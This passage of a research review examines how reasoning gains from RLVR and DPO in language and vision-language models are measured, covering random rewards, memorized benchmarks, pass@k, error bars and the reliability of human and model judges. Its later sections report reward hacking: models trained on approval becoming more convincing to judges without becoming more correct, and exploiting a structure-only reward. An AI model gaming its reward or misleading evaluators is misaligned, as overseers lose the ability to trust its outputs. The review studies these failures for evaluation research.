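Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced the effect to test questions that the Qwen models had probably seen before. They gave each model the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench questions released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2.0%.

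To get questions that no model could have memorized, the team wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions of any length. Rewarding right answers on these questions steadily raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Shao and colleagues had found a similar contrast between the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The coin-flip reward added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which the model could not have seen, the weak and meaningless rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one extra right answer.

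Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As training on wrong answers continued, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. This suggests that the model was learning to recall answers rather than to handle the problems better. They then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original and traced the recall to layers 18 to 20. Scaling certain neurons in those layers up or down raised or lowered performance on the contaminated benchmarks.

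One step in this argument assumes part of its conclusion. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, but a model can also improve for other reasons, as their own control on LiveMathBench shows. Accuracy there rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that training had brought out existing skills or a better answer format.

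The truncated-question test requires no model training, and it would suit MathVista's development questions, whose answers are public. If a multimodal model was given half of a question, filled in the rest and answered it without the picture, it would almost certainly have seen the question before.

### Why noise can train a model

With a coin-flip reward, the average advantage of every response is zero, so one might expect the updates to cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to clipping, the cap that GRPO places on each update. Once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction ε, a further rise earns nothing, so the most it can usefully gain is

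$$\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \leq \varepsilon\,\pi_{\text{old}}$$

If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 60% can gain 12 percentage points in one update, but a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Noise could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, such as reasoning in code.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated how large this bias can be and concluded that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. Clipping makes a model's responses less varied, but they found that this does not by itself raise accuracy. They also saw gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so data memorized by Qwen models can't be the whole explanation. In their account, random rewards do less damage to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded.

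A later experiment, reported in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), trained two saved versions of the open model OLMo-2 on the same stored responses, with the same rewards assigned by coin flip. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly afterward, when the developers had switched to more curated data. On newly generated problems, training on the earlier version's responses raised the later version's score by an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs and the earlier version's by 0.6. Both versions were rewarded for the same number of wrong responses, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

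Most of the average gain came from one run of the later version, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. A paper that reported only the one run would make the method look highly effective, even though a lucky sequence of coin flips caused the gain.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The model could not have learned mathematics from random tokens, so training must have made existing skills easier to use. The October 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* regards the dispute over clipping, memorization and model strength as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and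 models.

The random-reward control is useful even without an agreed explanation for its gains. On MATH-500, rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 7.7 points more than assigning rewards at random did, and only that difference is evidence that the information in the reward mattered.

### Multimodal models and DPO

Multimodal researchers have mostly removed information from the images rather than from the reward, as in the gray-canvas training of Ye and colleagues. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a control closer to a meaningless reward. One of its rewards depends on whether the model attends to the relevant part of the image. The control instead rewards attention to a random region of the same total area, fixed for each image so that the target is consistent. If accuracy rose as much with the random region as with the relevant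 one, attention to the relevant part could not explain the gain.

*From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) proposes a way to make RLVR on multimodal tasks more tolerant of wrong labels, but *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) still called the subject underexplored for vision-language models. The gap matters because most audits of multimodal training use Qwen2.5-VL, whose language component comes from the Qwen2.5 family. The coin-flip results make Qwen2.5-VL a poor choice as the only model in a study, though they don't prove that its gains are spurious.

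For DPO, the equivalent control is to choose the preferred response in each pair by coin flip. Writing d for log ρ_w − log ρ_l, the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\beta d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta d)$$

This is smallest at d = 0, where training starts. With random labels, DPO therefore has no consistent tendency to change the model, although the model could memorize individual labels over several passes through the data. In Mixed Preference Optimization, the generation loss would still train the model to imitate one response from each pair. If a gain remained with random labels, it would have to come from that imitation or from something else unrelated to which response was better.

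### Starting scores that are too low

A gain also looks larger if the starting model scores below its real ability. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the coin-flip experiment, showed that an irrelevant prompt raised untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over its default prompt, almost as much as 300 steps of training on a coin flip. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's question, substantially lowered the same model's accuracy. Much of the model's apparent gain from RLVR only restored the score it had without the template.

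Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with official figures for the same models. They argued that some of the reported gains came from poor evaluation of the starting models. They suggest that any claim of better reasoning should show, at minimum, that the trained model beats the original when the original's prompt includes a few worked examples.

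The program that reads the answers can cause the same problem. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) rescored the stored outputs of text-only models before and after RLVR. On one question from a science benchmark, the original model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained one puts B in a box. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxes marks the first one wrong. On 500 questions from that benchmark, such a program measured a gain of 30.6 points. A program that accepted either form measured 9.8, so 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain, came from the change in format.

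Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, format accounted for 82% of the gain measured with publicly available scoring programs, and 77% when language models read the responses instead. Format had almost no effect on the gain for a 32-billion-parameter pair. The same was true of free-form mathematics when the program read only boxed answers, because both models already boxed their answers there. The problem therefore depends on the model and benchmark. Developers could rescore any DPO-trained multimodal model, since this requires only the stored outputs.

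### Many attempts at the same question

Training can raise accuracy by making a model more reliable on questions it could already solve sometimes. To separate this from new ability, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If n attempts at a question contain c right answers, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a model tries the laps question four times. On the first attempt, it counts correctly and answers 53. On the second, it takes the middle value and also answers 53. The last two answers are wrong. Five of the six possible pairs of attempts contain at least one right answer, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. CoT-Pass@k also requires a correct trace, which only the first attempt has. Three of the six pairs include that attempt, so CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

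*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per question. The trained models solved more questions with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per question on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more than its trained version. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista and MathVision. The original models could also already produce the trained models' reasoning traces. The paper concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones.

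With enough attempts, a model can get a question right by guessing. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two open multimodal models, therefore measures pass@k only on the MathVista questions that are not multiple-choice. The report suggests that a model's pass@k before reinforcement learning arguably limits what it can reach afterward.

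Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading traces for the hardest questions that each model could solve. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 such questions and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, with one unclear case left out, the original model had at least one correct trace for five of six questions and the trained model for four of six. So the original model's successes were mostly not luck. But these were very few problems, all of them text, so we can't infer from them whether the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B read the images correctly in its rare successes.

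In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that pass@k gives the original model too much credit, and proposed CoT-Pass@k instead. An invented two-question example shows how the choice of measure can reverse a comparison.

| | Right per attempt, question A | Right per attempt, question B | pass@1 | pass@64 | CoT-Pass@64 |
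|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50%, all with correct traces | 5%, none with correct traces | 27.5 | 98.1 | 50.0 |
| Trained | 90%, all with correct traces | 1%, all with correct traces | 45.5 | 73.7 | 73.7 |

With 64 attempts, the original scores much higher on pass@64, but only because of lucky answers to question B. Wen and colleagues found such a reversal in real models. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the traces, and the trained version scored higher on CoT-Pass@k at every k up to 1,024. This result depends on the judge, which they checked by hand on some cases. They counted a trace as correct only if it was complete as well as accurate, so the original model could lose credit for skipping steps even when its reasoning was valid.

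### When outcome rewards favor correct traces

Wen and colleagues also proved a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the share of responses with correct traces, α the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, β the chance after an incorrect one, and σ the standard deviation of the reward. In a large group of responses, the average advantages are

$$\text{correct traces: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{incorrect traces: } \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

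If α is greater than β, correct traces have a positive advantage on average and incorrect traces have a negative one, so updates make correct traces more common.

In the hard question from the theory section, 5% of responses were right with sound traces and 20% were right with unsound ones. If sound traces always lead to the right answer, α is 1, β is about 0.21, and the average advantage is +1.73 for sound traces and −0.09 for unsound ones. But every right answer with an unsound trace also gets +1.73. The average for unsound traces is negative only because most of them end in wrong answers. The theorem is therefore compatible with the earlier derivation, in which ideal training doesn't change the share of right answers that have sound traces.

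Multiple-choice questions weaken the effect by raising β, since flawed reasoning can still lead to the right option. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats the chance of this as a mixture of random guessing and a systematic preference for some options, and tries to reduce it by designing better wrong options.

With images, the condition can fail if the judge sees only the text. As in the theory section, a text shortcut can give the right answer more often than valid reasoning from misread images. Then β is greater than α, and GRPO reduces the share of traces that such a judge would approve. If "correct" includes reading the image correctly, the condition almost always holds, but checking it requires a judge that can see the image.

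Work in 2026 has weakened the claim that RLVR can't extend what a model can do. Zhu and Kang found that a model trained on clean labels beat the original model on pass@k, while training on wrong labels lowered pass@k by up to 6.1 points for k above 1. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary RLVR often fails to raise pass@k at large k. Its method finds questions at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher model, and applies reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but the new ability may have come from the teacher. Neither result settles Wen and colleagues' objection, because pass@k still counts lucky answers as correct.

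### Right every time

A benchmark can also require every attempt to be right. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026) gives models 161 tasks on scientific images, along with tools for running code and inspecting the images. Each model tries every task three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi got all three answers right on 45% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 63%. Kimi therefore solved about 30% of tasks on some attempts but not all, compared with about 12% for GPT-6 Astra.

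The 18-point gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra in tasks answered correctly every time, 103 to 101, could easily be due to chance. Because these comparisons are between different models, they don't show what any training method contributed. They do show that two models can score very differently even when they can solve a similar range of tasks.

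Random guessing on a question with four options produces three right answers in a row only 1.6% of the time, but a shortcut that always works would also produce three right answers. The number of visual checks is not a reliable guide to accuracy. On a task about the weight of a protein, GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image, looked at it and answered correctly, while Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and answered incorrectly, apparently because it measured the printed label instead of the protein spot.

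### Error bars and training runs

Mixed Preference Optimization brought InternVL2-8B to 67.0% on MathVista's 1,000 development questions. The standard error of that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 64% to 70%. For a difference between two models on the same questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points under the earlier assumption that exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the questions. That assumption is realistic, since 23% of benchmark answers switched between right and wrong during one of Ye and colleagues' training runs.

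The table applies this figure to gains on MathVista, including some from two more reinforcement learning papers. *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) trains the PeBR-R1 models first on perception and then on reasoning. *Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with Diverse Solving Perspective* (2025) trains Qwen-VL-DP with several rewards and removes them one at a time.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Approximate standard errors |
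|---|---|---|
| Mixed Preference Optimization and its starting model, both reasoning | 10.2 | 7 |
| PeBR-R1-3B and its starting model | 8.9 | 6 |
| PeBR-R1-7B and its starting model | 7.8 | 6 |
| Two rounds of DPO by Tan and colleagues and their starting model | 6.3 | 4 |
| Mixed Preference Optimization and fine-tuning on preferred responses | 2.8 | 2 |
| DPO pairs with reasoning and with answers alone | 1.8 | 1.3 |
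| PeBR-R1-7B and a rival model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-DP with and without one of its rewards | 0.2–0.5 | 0.1–0.4 |

The gains over starting models are much larger than chance would be likely to produce. Most of the differences between training methods are too small to clearly rule out chance, although papers often use them to argue that a particular component helps. The smallest difference in the table amounts to two questions out of 1,000.

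These errors don't include randomness in sampling responses or training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine text-only models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy ranged from 5 to 15 points. The very large values came from small benchmarks such as AIME 2024, whose 30 problems are worth 3.3 points each. Repeatedly sampling a model with 67% accuracy on MathVista can't add a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points.

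Training the same model twice also gives different results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and its three runs had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.5 or less for one with 32 billion. Larger models are not always more stable, though. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters three times, and results varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or recipe.

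If each training run adds a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of a difference between two trained models rises from 1.4 to 2.0 points. The 2.8-point advantage of Mixed Preference Optimization over fine-tuning would then be only 1.4 standard errors, and a single pair of runs would be good evidence only if one method won by about four points. Picking the best run would add further error, because the best of five equally good runs would beat their average by about 1.2 points by chance alone.

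## Reading the traces

A person or another model has to read a trace to find out whether it is sound. Most of the audits below examined released models rather than comparing one model before and after preference optimization, so they show how often flawed reasoning accompanies right answers, but not how much of it the training caused.

### Human audits

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early expert audit of GPT-4V's reasoning about medical images. The model was given 207 questions from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each question, it had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to one of five options. Nine physicians, each covering one specialty, graded the three parts with the journal's explanation for reference.

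GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the physicians working without reference materials. But the physicians found at least one kind of error behind 35.5% of its right answers, about 60 of 169. They found errors in reading the image behind 27.2% of the right answers, in reasoning behind 12.4% and in medical knowledge behind 8.9%. In one case GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but didn't realize that two skin lesions seen from different angles had the same cause.

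The 35.5% figure depends on who did the grading. Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. When a second physician graded 34 of the cases, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 for image reading, 0.56 for knowledge and 0.70 for reasoning. Across specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so some graders may have missed flaws that a better-informed colleague would have caught. But the grade "partially correct" covered minor omissions, so not every flaw made the argument unsound.

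Audits of newer models have found similar problems. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports right answers whose justifications described features that weren't in the image. When a model misread an image at the start, its later steps often built on the error.

*MedEvo* (2026) reports results for a method that uses a hint to repair faulty medical traces from a chosen point onward. Human reviewers judged 88.3% of the repaired answers correct, but only 78.5% of the repaired reasoning grounded in the image. At least 9.8% of the repairs therefore had a right answer with ungrounded reasoning, even if every grounded trace had a right answer. The share could be as high as 21.5% if every ungrounded trace also had one. These bounds amount to 11% and 24% of the right answers. The reviewers also agreed less about grounding (kappa 0.70) than about answers (0.89).

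The criteria graders use matter as much as who the graders are. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), dermatologists rated explanations by two open medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. Factuality ratings were often near the top of the scale whether or not the diagnosis was right. Specificity ratings were a much better indicator of whether it was right. On hospital cases, MedGemma's specificity ratings averaged 4.1 to 4.3 for right diagnoses and 1.1 to 1.2 for wrong ones. Its explanations for wrong diagnoses were mostly true but didn't identify the features that distinguish one condition from another. An audit that checked only factuality would have found little wrong with them.

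### Labels for every step

A single grade for a whole rationale doesn't show where it fails. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025), from the group behind Mixed Preference Optimization, introduces VisualProcessBench, a test set with a human label on each step. It contains 2,866 solutions by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models to questions from MMMU, MathVision and three other benchmarks. Annotators saw the image, the question and the right answer, and marked 16,585 steps correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral, meaning the step contained no reasoning. They had to find every wrong step, not only the first, because models sometimes correct themselves.

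Thirteen people did this in three days, which is about 690 steps per person per day, or 42 seconds a step in an eight-hour day. The researchers reviewed about 10% of each batch and sent back batches in which they found mistakes, but at that speed some wrong labels must remain.

The benchmark scores a judge by macro F1, which gives correct and incorrect steps equal weight:

$$\text{macro F1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_1^{\text{correct}} + F_1^{\text{incorrect}}\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

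For incorrect steps, P is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and R is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags. For correct steps, P is the share of approved steps that are correct, and R is the share of correct steps that the judge approves. Random guessing scores about 50, and a judge that approves everything scores 41.

The open model InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones, for an average of 48.0. These scores and the label counts imply that it flagged roughly 14% of the wrong steps and 13% of the right ones, so it was nearly useless as a judge even though it approved most correct steps.

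Later models do better, but not by much. The table combines results from *VisualPRM* with those in Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, and *VRPRM* (2025), which reports the highest score.

| Judge | Type | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | General model | 48.0 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 60.3 |
| VisualPRM-8B | Process reward model | 62.0 |
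| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | 67.1 |
| EVPV-PRM | Process reward model | 67.5 |
| VRPRM | Process reward model | 69.2 |

Qwen-VL-PRM-7B is the process reward model that Jia and colleagues used in the training run where accuracy barely rose. Its score here suggests that it wasn't good at judging visual reasoning to begin with, which may be another reason for that result.

The general models in the table are old, and newer ones probably do better. On Hard2Verify, a text-only mathematics benchmark, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% at labeling steps and 70.6% at locating errors, according to a table in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026). *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) compared several judge models' labels for AI agents' steps with human labels. GPT-5.5 matched the human labels best, while the smaller models were not yet adequate for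 grading individual steps.

Process reward models also have a less obvious weakness. Their training labels often come from final answers, so they partly reward outcomes rather than reasoning. To label each step in VisualPRM's training data, a model continued the solution from that step 16 times, and the step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. If a step is so wrong that the model can only guess among four options afterward, its 16 guesses will almost always include the right one, and the step will count as correct. In VisualPRM's tests, a stricter threshold made the reward model worse. VRPRM's training used stricter thresholds on the same kind of scores, but no person verified its final labels either.

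A wrong step doesn't always make the argument wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps in text-only reasoning lead to the final answer, and found that models seldom use their erroneous steps to reach it. A model may make a mistake in one approach, drop it, and then solve the problem properly another way. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) allows for this by having GPT-5 label whether each step is correct and whether it is critical to the diagnosis. When labeling agents' steps, *Sandboxed Coding Agents* counts every step that depends on a wrong one as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake. The number of errors counted in the same trace can therefore vary with the labeling rules.

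### Model judges and what they agree on

People can't read millions of traces, so most recent audits rely on model judges. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira et al., 2026) gave its judge better evidence than usual. It used 899 questions about photographs whose objects and spatial relations people had already listed. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the list, the right answer and the trace, and scored how well the trace's reasoning matched the scene.

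Four of the nine models tested were at least 79% accurate but had shortcut rates above 39%. The shortcut rate counts correct answers whose reasoning the judge marked as unfaithful. Supervised fine-tuning on 28,350 traces written from the same kind of lists raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 78.9% to 85.0% and lowered its shortcut rate to 22%, the lowest of the nine. This is encouraging because accuracy and measured reasoning improved together.

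Some of the improvement may be stylistic, because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the training traces and a model from the same family judged the results. This is less worrying because a second judge, GPT-5.6, ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.88. The absolute rates are less certain, because a true statement about an object missing from the list could count as unfaithful, and so could a very short trace. The traces available from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were only a quarter to a third as long as the reference traces.

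Sousa and colleagues compared the judge with people on 198 items and found that it agreed with them as well as they agreed with one another. That is a low standard if the people often disagree, as the physicians in Jin and colleagues' study did about images.

Agreement between models can be much higher. For *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, the Apple team had three judges, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, decide whether each trace supported its answer. All three gave the same verdict on 89% to 94% of responses, depending on the benchmark. Pairwise kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.90. Kappa corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e that chance would produce:

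$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

This formula does not account for whether the verdicts are correct. Suppose that, of 100 traces, 70 are sound, 20 contain an error visible in the text, and 10 misdescribe the image. Two text-only judges with flawless logic would give the same verdict on every trace, so kappa would be 1, but both would approve the 10 that misdescribe the image, a third of the unsound traces. The Apple team's judges assessed consistency, which is easier to judge than soundness because it can usually be checked from the text alone.

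Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a paper on reasoning over audio, two people agreed 94% of the time on whether a trace was valid, yet kappa was −0.03 because they had accepted nearly every trace. Two people who each accept 97% of traces at random will also agree 94% of the time. A low kappa of this kind means that the sample had too few invalid traces to test the annotators, not that their labels are bad. The same annotators agreed only half the time on which of two traces had better reasoning.

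### A judge that can't see the image

A judge's instructions affect which errors it can catch. The judge that scored traces one at a time for Jia and colleagues did not see the image and was told to accept plausible visual details. Without such a rule, a text-only judge would have to fail almost every trace about a diagram. But in the same prompt, Jia and colleagues also asked it to consider the "correct use of given conditions or visual facts", which it could not check.

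Suppose one response to the laps question reads the table correctly as 53, 53, 53, 55 and 55, and another misreads it as 53, 53, 53, 53 and 55. Both count properly and answer 53. Under these instructions, both deserve the top score of 1.0, defined as a "clear, logically coherent, and mathematically sound derivation".

The ranking prompt, which led to the best results, leaves out the rule about plausible details but doesn't supply the image either. A judge comparing the two responses could notice that they contradict each other but couldn't tell which one describes the table correctly, so it might favor the more confident or detailed description. Training would then reward that style along with any real improvement in logic.

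The judge that measured consistency afterward had a different task, and its mistakes were different too. Jia and colleagues inspected its verdicts by hand and describe two recurring errors, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. Some questions print the options inside the image, so a trace may end with "the red triangle" when the final answer is "B". The judge can't tell that these match and may flag a contradiction. It may also miss a late revision in the trace that a person would accept as the model's real conclusion.

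Both errors are false alarms, which make the stricter score too low. They would distort the comparison between the starting and trained models only if they became more common during training. Unreadable option letters probably didn't, since the test questions stayed the same. Late changes of answer may have, because Jia and colleagues found that outcome-only training amplified them on open-ended questions.

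### From a pass rate to a share of sound traces

If researchers know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can correct for them. Let t be the share of sound traces that the judge passes and f the share of unsound traces that it passes, its false-pass rate. If a share s of all traces is sound, the overall pass rate P and the corrected estimate of s are

$$P = t\,s + f\,(1-s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{P-f}{t-f}$$

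Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge passes 95% of sound traces and 30% of unsound ones, and passes 80% of a model's traces overall. Then the estimated share of sound traces is s = (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%.

Now suppose developers train the model to pass this judge more often, and the pass rate rises to 90%. With the old error rates, the formula gives 92% sound traces, an apparent gain of 15 points. But if the false-pass rate has risen to 75%, the true share of sound traces is (0.90 − 0.75)/(0.95 − 0.75), or 75%, which is slightly lower than before training even though the pass rate rose by ten points.

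Some rise in the false-pass rate is unavoidable. In the ideal optimum from the theory section, rewarding approval multiplies the odds of every approved trace, relative to rejected ones, by the same factor. Raising approval from 80% to 90% takes a factor of 2.25. Unsound traces that the judge mistakenly approves therefore become more common, even as those it rejects become rarer.

| Percent | Before training | After ideal training | After training in the example |
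|---|---|---|---|
| Traces the judge passes | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Unsound traces it passes | 30 | 49 | 75 |
| Sound traces, estimated with the old error rates | 77 | 92 | 92 |
| Sound traces, true share | 77 | 84 | 75 |

Ideal training raises the true share of sound traces by seven points here, but the gain looks twice as large when estimated with the old error rates. In the example, the false-pass rate reaches 75% as unsound but approved traces grow from 7% to 19% of the model's output. Reweighting whole groups of approved and rejected traces can't produce that much growth, so the model must have shifted toward the particular kinds of unsound trace that the judge wrongly approves.

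The correction also becomes more sensitive to errors in the false-pass rate as that rate approaches t. With a pass rate of 90%, a false-pass rate of 70% would imply that 80% of traces are sound, while one of 80% would imply only 67%. To estimate the false-pass rate, people would have to label fresh traces. A random sample of 300 would include about 75 unsound ones and give the rate a standard error of five percentage points. But the same 300 labels would also give the share of sound traces directly, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Once a judge has become this unreliable, its verdicts add little to the human labels needed to correct them.

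### Training on approval

Researchers first measured this problem in text models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in DPO and related methods, even though these use no separate reward model. Quality often began to fall during the first pass through the training data. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) raises the same concern about models that score steps. It alters traces in ways that change whether they are correct, and measures whether the score goes up.

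Human approval can fail as a target too. In a 2024 study led by Jiaxin Wen, people with a few minutes per question judged a text model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback. The training made the model better at convincing the judges, but not at getting answers right. The judges' false-pass rate rose, as in the hypothetical example above. They accepted wrong answers more often by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems.

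The closest multimodal evidence comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the structure of the response and strongly favored refusals. They call this reward "outcome-only", but unlike the outcome rewards discussed so far, it never checks the answer. They used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to compare responses from before and after training.

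The smallest model's reward rose steadily during training, while its ratings from the larger model fell by about one point on a ten-point scale. The larger model classed 42.6% of the trained model's responses as reward hacking, meaning they exploited the reward without doing the task. This share was higher among responses that earned more reward than before. Reward hacking was less common in the 32-billion-parameter model, at 18.3% of responses, but 54.9% of its responses were still worse than before training.

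A reward that also matched keywords from a reference answer improved average ratings at every model size. But when Yao and colleagues then added a keyword check for visual evidence, the smallest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear cases and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. A model can earn points on this check by naming things that might be in the image. On questions about charts, having a multimodal judge check the evidence reduced hacking. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was also the evaluator elsewhere in the study, so this result doesn't show whether people would see the same improvement.

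These experiments used GRPO and two other reinforcement learning algorithms, not DPO, and the worst results came from rewards that few developers would choose. They also don't measure whether people find the bad responses convincing. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) suggests why people might. It gave three frontier models synthetic clinical photographs, alone or with a radiograph. When the radiograph suggested a diagnosis, the models tended to report matching findings in the photograph that weren't there. Someone reading only the explanation would seem to have two independent pieces of evidence for the diagnosis, so the ungrounded findings could make the explanation more persuasive. The study didn't train the models or test readers.

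### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest protection is to evaluate with a judge that was not used in training. This works to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the training judge. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) uses annotator models from two different families for this reason, and sends examples to different kinds of human review depending on whether the models agree.

*VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement between judges as a warning. Three judges see the image and score each step for visual support, logic and relevance. Scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 pass, while 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 fail, even though both sets average 0.7. In the closely related *A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (2026), however, all three judges were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had also written the steps. If that model misreads a picture,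 its copies may well misread it the same way and agree. The method raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, but accuracy doesn't show how many bad steps the judges passed.

Giving a judge the image doesn't ensure that it reads the image correctly. *Grounding the Score* gives an example in which VisualPRM, which sees the image, rewarded a fluent step about a cylindrical hole that didn't exist. The paper's remedy makes visual claims explicit. The model lists the visual fact behind each step, and a second model separately extracts facts from the image. A program then scores how well each of the M claims matches those facts, from 0 to 1, and combines the scores p_j into a reliability

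$$r \approx \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M} p_j\Big)^{1/M}$$

If five claims all score 0.9, r is 0.9, but if one drops to 0.01, r falls to 0.37. A low r pulls the scores of all steps that depend on the image toward neutral. With this addition, Qwen3-VL-235B's score on VisualProcessBench rose from 58.5 to 65.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 67.1 to 68.6.

The researchers used the method to choose among finished responses, not to train the model that writes them. If the score were used as a training reward, the model could learn to leave doubtful claims off its list of visual facts, because a step that lists none keeps its full score.

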